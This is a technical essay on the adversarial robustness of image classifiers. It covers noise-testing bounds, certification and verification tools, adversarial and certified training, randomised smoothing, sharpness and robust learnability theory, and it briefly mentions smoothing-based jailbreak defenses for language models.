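Sutton and colleagues explain why noise fails with a short calculation. Suppose a data point is a distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary, and we add noise $z$ drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\rho > d$ in $n$ dimensions. Let $\nu$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. The noise crosses the boundary only if it moves the point by at least $d$ along $\nu$, so we can write $z = d\nu + w$ with $w \cdot \nu \ge 0$. Then

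$$\|z\|^2 = d^2 + 2d\,(w \cdot \nu) + \|w\|^2 \ge d^2 + \|w\|^2.$$

Since $\|z\| \le \rho$, the remainder $w$ has length at most $\sqrt{\rho^2 - d^2}$. All the changes that cross the boundary therefore fit into half a ball of that smaller radius. Volume in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$th power of the radius, so the chance of crossing is at most

$$\frac12\Big(1 - \frac{d^2}{\rho^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

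For a fixed ratio of noise to distance, this shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

The positive distance is essential. In their model where the typical distance goes to zero, the data fill two half-balls of radius 1 whose flat faces touch, and the boundary runs between them. In $n$ dimensions, a typical point is about $1/\sqrt n$ from the boundary, and noise of length 1 moves it along $\nu$ by a similar amount. About a quarter of the noisy copies change label, however high the dimension. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, this share falls exponentially with the dimension. Testing with noise can therefore be less likely to detect a network whose boundary is close to the data than one whose boundary touches them.

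### How the bound compares with trained networks

In their CIFAR-10 experiment on pairs of classes, Sutton and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss at each correctly classified image and tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5. They defined the attack length as the shortest step that flipped the label, and drew the 2000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length.

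For the median pair, the table shows the share of vulnerable test images whose predicted class changed at least once under noise. It also shows what the bound allows in CIFAR-10's 3072 dimensions if the decision boundary is flat and exactly one attack length from the image.

| Noise radius ÷ attack length | Bound for one noisy copy | Bound for any of 2000 copies | Images flipped by any of 2000 copies |
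|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 \times 10^{-193}$ | $10^{-189}$ | 0.17% |
| 5 | $3 \times 10^{-28}$ | $6 \times 10^{-25}$ | 2.57% |
| 10 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.02% | 40.57% |

Noise was much less effective than the attack, as the theory predicts, but it flipped far more images than the bound allows. At least one of the two assumptions must therefore be wrong for many images.

The attack length is easier to doubt because the attack searched only one direction per image, so its length is an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary. For some pairs of classes, noise no longer than the attack changed the predicted class of a few images (up to 0.26% of the vulnerable test images). This could not happen if the attack had found the nearest boundary point.

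A flat boundary could explain the last row if the attack had overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 1.6 or more for some 40% of the images. Explaining the first row would require an overestimate by a factor of about eight for roughly one image in 600. These factors come from the spread of the noise, which along any one direction is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\rho/\sqrt n$. With 2000 tries in 3072 dimensions, the chance of at least one flip reaches one half when the distance to a flat boundary is about 6% of the noise radius. In the last row, where the noise radius is ten times the attack length, that distance is 61% of the attack length.

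Real boundaries also bend, and noise at ten times the attack length reaches far beyond the region where a flat approximation is reasonable. Several flat pieces nearby would not explain the excess. Paiton and colleagues could go through about fifty perpendicular directions before the changes became visible, and a flat piece in each would raise the 0.02% to at most 1%. A stronger attack would show how much of the excess comes from overestimated distances and how much from the shape of the boundary.

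Even when noise could flip a label, usually only a few of the random changes did so. In one example, with noise ten times as long as the attack, 83 of the 2000 changes flipped the label of a cat and only 4 flipped that of an aeroplane. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 numbers, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, while noise ten times as long flipped only 2.5% of those.

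Sutton and colleagues conclude that detecting adversarial vulnerability with random noise takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension $n$ if the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the decision boundary. A modest number of samples is enough only if the noise grows with $\sqrt n$. For an even chance that at least one of 2000 samples changes the label, the noise radius must be about 16 times the distance on CIFAR-10 and about 114 times on ImageNet. A tester could still compare two networks by increasing the noise until each one's labels begin to change. The comparison is uninformative if the noise ruins the images or the two networks' decision boundaries have very different shapes.

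### Training on noisy images

If noise rarely pushes images across a boundary, training on noisy images should do little to move the boundary. Sutton and colleagues tested this by adding new noise to each image every time they used it in training. The table gives medians over nine pairs of classes, calculated from their results for each pair. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the strongest noise is as large as the whole range.

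| Largest noise per pixel value | Test accuracy | Correctly classified images open to attack | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.05 |

For the median pair, training with noise increased the share of images open to attack. The attacks became longer than without noise only at the strongest setting, which lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Even that increase may be partly an artefact because, according to the paper, the less accurate networks probably misclassify the images that were closest to the boundary, and these then drop out of the average.

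The bound may explain why the weakest noise did not help. This noise has a typical length of about 3.2, nearly four times the attack length of 0.83. If a flat boundary were 0.83 away, fewer than one in $10^{40}$ noisy copies of this length would cross it. The network can fit all the noisy copies without moving the boundary, so the error on noisy labels hardly distinguishes a stable network from an unstable one either. This argument does not apply to methods that classify by a vote over many noisy copies, because they replace the network with a different classifier.

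### Where the stable network fails

A certificate covers every change up to its stated size, including those that noise would almost never produce. It also distinguishes the two networks. In ten dimensions, we can certify the stable network at every example for changes of up to 0.158, whereas the unstable network has no certificate of positive size at a label-1 example.

Part (iii) of the theorem is about what such certificates leave open. It takes the stable network $\tilde f$, whose cube has half-side $(1+\varepsilon/2)/\sqrt n$, and changes the data instead of the network. (Here $\varepsilon$ again describes the gap between the classes.)

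In part (iii)(a), all the label-1 data move outwards to the corners of the stable network's own cube. The network still labels everything correctly, but its boundary now passes through every label-1 example, so it fails just as the unstable network did. Bastounis and colleagues compare this to a "no free lunch" principle. The result is less surprising given that every classifier that uses both labels has a boundary somewhere, and some distribution will put data on it. A network with a slightly larger cube is stable for the moved data. Part (iii)(a) does establish that nobody can certify a network as stable without saying for which data.

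Part (iii)(b) moves only $k$ of the $2^n$ corners, from $v$ to $(1+\varepsilon/2)v$. Each corner has probability $1/2^{n+1}$, so a new example falls on a moved corner with probability $k/2^{n+1}$. The probability that a sample of $M$ examples contains no moved corner is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\Big)^M.$$

When this happens, we can certify $\tilde f$ at every example in the sample, but an arbitrarily small change would flip its label at a moved corner.

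The proof does not check whether the moved corners are still far enough from the label-0 data, and at first sight they may not be. Some coordinate of each label-0 example exceeds $(1+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, while the coordinates of a moved corner have size $(1+\varepsilon/2)/\sqrt n$. Comparing coordinates therefore guarantees a distance of only $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$, half of what the theorem may require. But the label-0 examples $x$ and the original corners $v$ all have length 1, and for such vectors

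$$\|x - (1+s)v\|^2 = s^2 + (1+s)\|x - v\|^2.$$

With $s = \varepsilon/2$, the right-hand side is larger than $\|x-v\|^2$. Moving a corner outwards therefore takes it farther from every label-0 example, and the separation condition holds for the same $\delta$ as before. The same calculation covers (iii)(a).

When $n = 30$ and $k = 1$, one of about 1.07 billion corners has moved. A new example falls on it with probability $1/2^{31}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{-10}$, so a sample of a million examples misses it with probability 0.9995. A 95% chance of including it requires about 6.4 billion examples. Bastounis and colleagues link such unseen examples to "dark data", meaning data that exist but cannot be accessed, and conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the network on datasets exponentially large in $n$.

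### What a certified sample says about new data

The failure in this example is hard to find because it is rare. If someone used the network a million times a day, an example on the moved corner would turn up about once in six years. Even then, the network would label it correctly unless something also disturbed the input.

A certified sample does limit how common such examples can be. Let $p$ be the probability that the network lacks the stated stability at a new example. If $M$ independent examples all receive certificates, an event of probability $(1-p)^M \le e^{-pM}$ has occurred. For $p = 3/M$ this is already below 5%. So with 95% confidence,

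$$p \le \frac{3}{M}.$$

If the network also labels all $M$ examples correctly, the same bound applies to its robust risk under the 0–1 loss. The bound does not depend on the dimension, so a million certified examples limit the failure rate to three in a million whether the inputs have 30 coordinates or 150,528. If 1% of the corners had moved instead of a single corner, the failure rate would be 0.5% whatever the dimension, and 600 examples would include at least one moved corner with 95% probability.

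The theorem therefore rules out absolute guarantees from a certified sample, but not probabilistic ones. The sample needs to be exponentially large only if the failures to be ruled out are exponentially rare.

The probabilistic guarantee requires three conditions. The $M$ examples must have played no part in training or choosing the network, since otherwise the network might be stable only around them. They must also be independent, so a thousand frames of one video do not count as a thousand examples. Future data must come from the same distribution as the examples, and (iii)(a) changes that distribution.

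An attacker may break the last condition too. $p$ limits how often an attack can succeed when the attacker can only disturb inputs that arrive naturally. An attacker who also chooses the starting inputs can search for the rare fragile ones, so $p$ no longer limits the success rate.

Whether the method is practical depends on the tolerable failure rate. Suppose each certificate takes 100 seconds. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand takes 3,000 certificates, or about three and a half days on one machine. Showing that it is at most one in a billion takes three billion certificates, or about 9,500 years.

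### What current verifiers can prove

Producing the certificates is a research field of its own, with an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks with 3618 separate problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

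Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. For stability, the set contains every image within a stated distance of a given image, and the property is that the network gives them all the same label. The tool proves the property, finds a counterexample or gives up.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of every neuron over the whole set of inputs. If these bounds show that the correct class always has the highest score, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool picks a ReLU neuron that could be either active or inactive and treats the two cases separately, which tightens the bounds in each. Every further split can double the number of cases, so the tool runs out of time on some problems.

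The networks in the 2026 benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The top of this range is a poor guide to what the tools can certify, because VGG-16 appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters.

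Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark that gives a clearer idea of the state of the art in certification. He trained six convolutional networks with methods designed to make certification succeed, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1000 seconds per image. The size of a change to an image is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Dataset and size of change | Network | Accuracy | Certified and correct | Timed out |
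|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

If the test images played no part in training or selection, the first row implies that between about 65.1% and 67.0% of new images of the same kind would receive a certificate. This falls well short of every example passing, but the guarantee is usable and does not weaken as the number of input dimensions grows.

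The first two rows also show that certification can fail to settle which of two networks is more stable. The standard network was certified on almost six percentage points more images than the wide one, but a timeout leaves an image's status unknown. If each network were stable at every image that timed out, the totals would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one, reversing the order. The wide network's timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computing. Kaulen calls complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for progress on certifiably robust networks.

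Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Some benchmarks contain problems with known answers, including some with counterexamples hidden so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the most promising ones. Its developer describes its claims that a property holds as high-confidence but unsound, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

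Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks with finite precision, and the two can disagree near a decision boundary. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, but they allow its output to miss the constraint by up to $10^{-4}$. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but cannot show that another tool's proof is wrong. The theorem's stable network would be hard to judge under these rules because its score is exactly zero throughout its cube, so every input there is within the tolerance of a negative score. Adding a positive bias to its output, large compared with the tolerance, would remove the ambiguity.

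Some proofs cover a whole region instead of being tied to a sampled point. Ladner and colleagues include cersyve, a benchmark of networks for control systems, in which the tool must prove a safety property for every state in a bounded region. Such a proof rules out a failure like the one in (iii)(b) at unsampled states in that region. These systems have only two to six state variables, and the designers know what must hold in every state. For photographs, nobody can write down the correct label for every possible array of pixels, so the certificates remain tied to individual examples.

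## Which training objectives can tell the two networks apart, and at what cost?

Certification can distinguish the theorem's two networks only after they have been trained. One way to use the same information during training is to minimise robust risk, which depends on the network's output around each example as well as at the example itself. For any perturbation size below $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$, the robust risk is at least $1/2$ for the unstable network and zero for the stable one.

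This separation depends on choosing a suitable size. The table gives the robust risk of three cubes in ten dimensions, with the label-0 examples at the axis points. The third cube is the most stable for these data.

| Largest change | Unstable cube (half-side 0.316) | Stable cube (0.474) | Best cube (0.658) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

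At a perturbation size of 0.2, the proof's two networks again have equal robust risk. At 0.4, the best cube has the highest risk of the three, and the other two do no better than a classifier that gives every input the same label. If the size is too small, robust risk can't separate stable cubes from less stable ones. At 0.01, every cube with a half-side between about 0.326 and 0.99 has zero robust risk, including one whose boundary is only 0.01 from the corners.

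### Adversarial training

For a large network, finding the exact maximum inside the robust risk is usually too expensive, so adversarial training searches for a bad change instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a standard version for CIFAR-10. The set $\mathcal S$ of allowed changes contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255. The search starts from a random change in $\mathcal S$ and repeats the step

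$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

ten times. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha = 2/255$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection then brings any value that has moved too far back to the limit. The outer update is an ordinary gradient step on the weights and biases, computed at the changed image instead of the original. The ten-step search makes each training iteration nine times as expensive.

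For the cubes, with both networks at scale $\kappa = 10$, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.347 for the unstable network and 0.349 for the stable one, so minimising it slightly favours the unstable network. Under the worst-case change of Euclidean length up to 0.1, the cross-entropy becomes 1.60 for the unstable network and 0.35 for the stable one.

The gradients change too. At an unperturbed corner of the unstable cube, all the hidden neurons are off, so the label-1 examples have no effect on the first-layer biases. When the search pushes a corner outside the cube, the neurons for the faces it crosses switch on, and moving those faces outwards lowers the loss. On the axis-point data, this outward pull on each face is at least ten times as strong as the inward pull from the label-0 examples. The outward pull stops once the cube contains every perturbed corner, so training makes the network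 stable up to the chosen radius but does not push the faces out any further.

### When the search misses the worst change

The search can only underestimate the worst loss. If it returns $\hat\delta$, then

$$\ell(f(x+\hat\delta), y) \ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side. The right-hand side may stay high if the network becomes harder to search without becoming more stable.

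Training with a faster search can greatly reduce robustness when larger input changes are allowed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. One method, FreeAT, saves time by using each gradient calculation to update both the network and the input change. At 8/255, FreeAT reached 40.23% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.95% for training with a ten-step search. At 16/255, the figures were 0.00% and 22.29%.

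Even the ten-step method reached only 11.48% accuracy at 32/255, barely above the 10% that a constant classifier would get. This is partly due to the task itself, because some CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are only 0.212 apart, and a network can be stable at both images only if they are at least 64/255, or 0.251, apart.

A search for the input change with the highest cross-entropy can miss a change that causes a misclassification. Suppose the correct class is the first of three. A change that gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a cross-entropy of 0.92, but the network still predicts the correct label. A change that gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0 makes the predicted label wrong, but its cross-entropy is 0.80, so the search selects the first, harmless change. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for treating adversarial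 training as a non-zero-sum game, in which attacker and defender optimise different quantities.

Evaluation has the same weakness as training, because a weak attack makes an unstable network look stable. An early edition of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists several published methods whose accuracy is over 89% on ordinary inputs but less than 2% under attack.

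### Interval bounds

Certified training replaces the search with an upper bound on the worst loss. The simplest method follows a whole box of inputs through the network. If every coordinate can move by up to $r$, the total that enters a first-layer neuron lies in the interval

$$w \cdot x + b \ \pm\ r \sum_i |w_i|.$$

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends gives an interval for the neuron's output. Each later layer combines these intervals in the same way, and the last layer gives an interval for the score. Training applies the cross-entropy to the worse end of that interval. If this end is on the correct side of the threshold, the example has a certificate.

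The calculation takes about twice as much work as an ordinary evaluation of the network, and on the cubes it is exact. With $r = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 10$, the average cross-entropy on the bounds is 5.00 for the unstable cube and 0.35 for the stable one. (The first figure is higher than the 1.60 above because a box of half-side 0.1 contains longer changes than a ball of radius 0.1.)

Interval bounds are looser for most networks. Suppose two neurons both compute $x + 1$ near the data, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero there, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from $-2r$ to $2r$. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so training for tight bounds can exclude networks that are stable but hard to bound.

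The restriction lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks in Kaulen's verification benchmark, trained to make certification succeed for perturbations of up to 8/255, classified about 57% of unperturbed images correctly and had certificates for about 35%. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. These results are not directly comparable, because Bartoldson's network was trained with far more data and computing power, and surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof.

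### Lipschitz-margin training

The ratio of score margin to Lipschitz constant gives another certificate. To train for it with labels $y = \pm 1$, one subtracts from each margin the most that a change of length $r$ could remove, and applies the cross-entropy to what is left:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(y\,s(x) - Lr)}\big).$$

This objective assumes that the change is small in the norm used to measure $L$. It also uses the network's steepest slope anywhere, even if the score is much flatter near the data.

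With $\kappa = 10$ and $r = 0.1$, the objective favours the unstable cube, with a value of 1.61 against 1.66 for the stable one. Both cubes have the same Lipschitz constant and a score of zero at the corners, so they receive the same penalty there. The unstable cube has larger margins at the label-0 examples, which gives it the lower total.

The objective still leads to a stable network if training can search the whole architecture. The network that sums the absolute values of the coordinates has a radius of 0.342 at every example and the same Lipschitz constant as the cubes. At the same scale, its objective value is about 0.0005. Lipschitz-margin training therefore selects networks whose stability this certificate can prove, which do not include the proof's stable cube.

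### Randomised smoothing

In experiments by Sutton and colleagues, training with random noise did little to move the boundary. Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but it replaces the network $f$ with a classifier $g$, which outputs the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate.

The vote comes with a certificate. Suppose the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$. In the worst case, the region where $f$ gives this label ends at a flat boundary. For the label to win with probability $p$, this boundary must be a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Moving the input by less than this distance leaves the winner with more than half of the votes, so the radius of $g$ is at least

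$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Smoothing the networks makes the unstable one mislabel examples it had fit, so the error on labels is enough to tell the two apart. With $\sigma = 0.05$ in ten dimensions, only about one in 1024 noisy copies of a corner stays inside the unstable cube, so the vote mislabels every label-1 example. For the stable cube, 99.2% of the copies stay inside, which certifies a radius of 0.121.

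Too much noise removes the advantage. At $\sigma = 0.1$, only 56% of the copies stay inside the stable cube and the certified radius falls to 0.014. At $\sigma = 0.2$, only 9% stay inside, and the vote is also wrong.

The certificate is also statistical, because we have to estimate $p$ by running the network many times. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of $3.8\sigma$. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, which is about 15 times that radius on CIFAR-10 and 100 times on ImageNet. The network must therefore recognise images under changes much larger than the certified radius, which tends to reduce its accuracy on clean images.

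### Sharpness-aware training

All of these methods require a choice of input change. Sharpness-aware training avoids that choice by perturbing the parameters instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\phi\| \le \rho} R_{\text{emp}}(\theta + \phi).$$

This objective favours flat minima. Practitioners usually approximate the inner maximum with a single gradient step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

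For the two cubes, flatness and stability agree when we measure the error on labels and change only the first-layer biases. Moving any face of the unstable cube inwards immediately causes errors, whereas the stable cube causes none until some bias has changed by more than $\kappa\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$, which is $0.158\kappa$ in the ten-dimensional example.

This tolerance depends on $\kappa$, although the labels and radii do not. If each bias can change by 0.01, the stable cube tolerates the change with $\kappa = 1$ but not with $\kappa = 0.01$. The cube with $t = 1.01$, whose radius is only 0.003, tolerates it with $\kappa = 10$. A fixed $\rho$ can therefore rank a fragile network above a stable one.

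The problem remains with cross-entropy. Two of the earlier networks built on the unstable cube's hidden layer had equal cross-entropy but radii of 0.108 and 0.000003 at the corners. Their scales were 31.3 and 1,000,000, and their output biases were 10.7 and 10. Increasing every first-layer bias by 0.1 lowers the score at each corner by 1 in both networks, so it does not distinguish them. Changing every first-layer bias by 1% of its own size does distinguish them, lowering the first network's score at the corners from 10.7 to 9.7 and the second's from 10 to about $-31{,}600$.

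Relative changes to the first-layer weights correspond closely to the robustness radius. Suppose each neuron's weight vector, which has length $\kappa$ in the cube networks, changes by at most $\rho\kappa$. Every data point has length 1, so each neuron's input also changes by at most $\rho\kappa$, which has the same effect as moving the corresponding face of the cube by at most $\rho$. Every data point therefore keeps its label as long as $\rho$ is below the radius $r(t)$ that the cube guarantees.

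However, the sharpness comparison has to leave the output bias unperturbed. Both of the proof's networks give the corners a score of exactly zero, so lowering the output bias by any amount misclassifies every label-1 example. A positive output bias would protect the stable network from this. Sharpness can tell the two networks apart, but only with a suitable scale and choice of parameters to perturb.

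### When minimising robust risk fails

A classifier can have low robust risk on a sample but high robust risk on new data. In ordinary classification, ERM succeeds with enough data if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that ERM will achieve low robust risk.

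Their construction starts with $3m$ inputs so far apart that the balls around them do not overlap. Every classifier in the class correctly labels all of these inputs $+1$. But each classifier also has $m$ bad points, which it labels $-1$, one close to each of $m$ of the $3m$ inputs. There is one classifier for each choice of $m$ inputs, and no two classifiers share a bad point.

The class has a VC dimension of at most 1, since no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. All the classifiers have zero ordinary risk, but their robust errors can occur at any $m$ of the $3m$ centres.

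Now suppose the data come only from $2m$ of the centres. One classifier has its bad points at the other $m$, so its robust risk is zero. Given $m$ examples, a learner can achieve zero robust empirical risk by choosing a classifier with no bad points near them. But the examples don't determine which of the remaining centres belong to the distribution. On average over the possible distributions, at least half of the chosen classifier's $m$ bad points fall near centres that do belong, so its average robust risk is at least $1/4$. Therefore, for some distribution, the robust risk exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$.

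This argument applies to every proper learner (any rule that outputs a member of the class), not just robust ERM. To show that no amount of data is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine one such construction for every $m$ into a single class, whose VC dimension is still at most 1.

An improper learner may output a function outside the class, which makes the problem easy here. A majority vote of any three classifiers from the construction for a given $m$ is $+1$ everywhere, because no two of them share a bad point and so at most one can be wrong at any input.

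Montasser and colleagues prove that a majority vote of classifiers can learn robustly for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small parts of the sample and combines the results by boosting, a method that concentrates on cases where earlier classifiers failed. After enough rounds, for every allowed change to every training example, at least five ninths of the classifiers are correct. The number of examples needed can be exponential in the VC dimension.

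Montasser and colleagues show this failure for a carefully built class, not for common neural networks. A vote of several networks is itself a larger network, so what counts as improper for one architecture may be proper for another. Still, the theorem shows that replacing the risk in ERM with robust risk is not always enough.

Even when robust learning is possible, it can take more data than standard learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result of Schmidt and colleagues (2018) for mixtures of two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. A constant number of examples, independent of $d$, is enough for standard accuracy, but robust accuracy requires at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. Ignoring constants, this is about 7 examples for the dimension of CIFAR-10 and 33 for that of ImageNet.

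### Checking every ball

Bastounis and colleagues regard adversarial training as a potential way to overcome the instability in their theorem. Their reservation is that it must check every point in a ball around each example, which can be "computationally and numerically overwhelming for large $n$". (The printed discussion gives these balls a radius of $\alpha/n$, while the theorem uses $\alpha/\sqrt n$.)

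Checking stability by enumerating points certainly takes a huge amount of computation, because covering a ball in $n$ dimensions with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^n$ of them, or more than $10^{924}$ in the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. But a method that uses the network's formula need not enumerate points. Interval bounds cover the whole box around an example in roughly the time of two ordinary evaluations, but they are too loose for many networks. Checking takes so much computation because the answer must be accurate for an arbitrary network, not just because there are so many points.

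Bastounis and colleagues also call for "more appropriate models of reality" in statistical learning theory, to replace the usual distribution-agnostic assumptions. Their theorem already contains a modest assumption that could help, a separation $\delta$ between the classes, but the empirical risk doesn't use it. If $\delta$ takes its largest permitted value, $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, then $\delta/2$ is exactly the distance that the stable network guarantees. A learner that knew $\delta$ could then use $\delta/2$ as the limit in the robust risk and reject the unstable network.

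### How much robust accuracy costs

Accuracy under AutoAttack is the most direct measure of progress on images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each track. The 8/255 and 4/255 limits apply to the change in each pixel value, and the 0.5 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

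| Dataset and size of change | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible in 2026. Researchers still rely on the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, takes 17 of its 21 ImageNet classifiers from there.

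Part of the gap in clean accuracy exists because the best ordinary models use different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary networks of the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 percentage points on the first track, 4.0 on the second, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The accuracy figures for ordinary networks come from other papers and model collections, so differences in training recipes also affect these gaps.

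Extra data can reduce the clean accuracy lost through robust training. In RobustBench's 2020 list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with additional images had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% accuracy under attack, compared with 85.29% and 57.14% for the same architecture trained without them. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison used no additional data.

The amount of computation is harder to reduce. To reach 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, mixing one real image with every seven synthetic ones. This took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 small training images. They trained many smaller networks and fitted formulas for the loss based on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. From these formulas, they predict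 that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the attacked images rather than in the network. Three members of the research team correctly identified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. If people could also identify every image the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues used these answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the misclassified images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%.

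Three researchers are a small sample, and the images were unusually hard, but the result challenges the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. Yang and colleagues measured distances between real photographs, which can't settle the question because an attacked image can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any photograph of another class.

### Large vision and language models

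Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports that adversarial training of a very large vision transformer on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B raised the record accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points, when the attack could change each pixel value only by a limited amount.

Results for models that combine images and text need more caution. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.93% accuracy at 4/255 on OxfordPets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, compared with 12.27% for the best earlier method. Training used only a two-step search at 1/255. The test used two gradient-based attacks, whereas the full AutoAttack has four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. A network could do well on the smaller test merely because its gradients had become uninformative, so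 the full AutoAttack would be a useful check.

For language models, even the set of allowed changes to the input is unclear. Robey applies smoothing to them in SmoothLLM, which defends against jailbreaks (prompts designed to draw objectionable content from a model) by running the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the results. But the assumption that a small change does not change the right answer fails to carry over to text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request.
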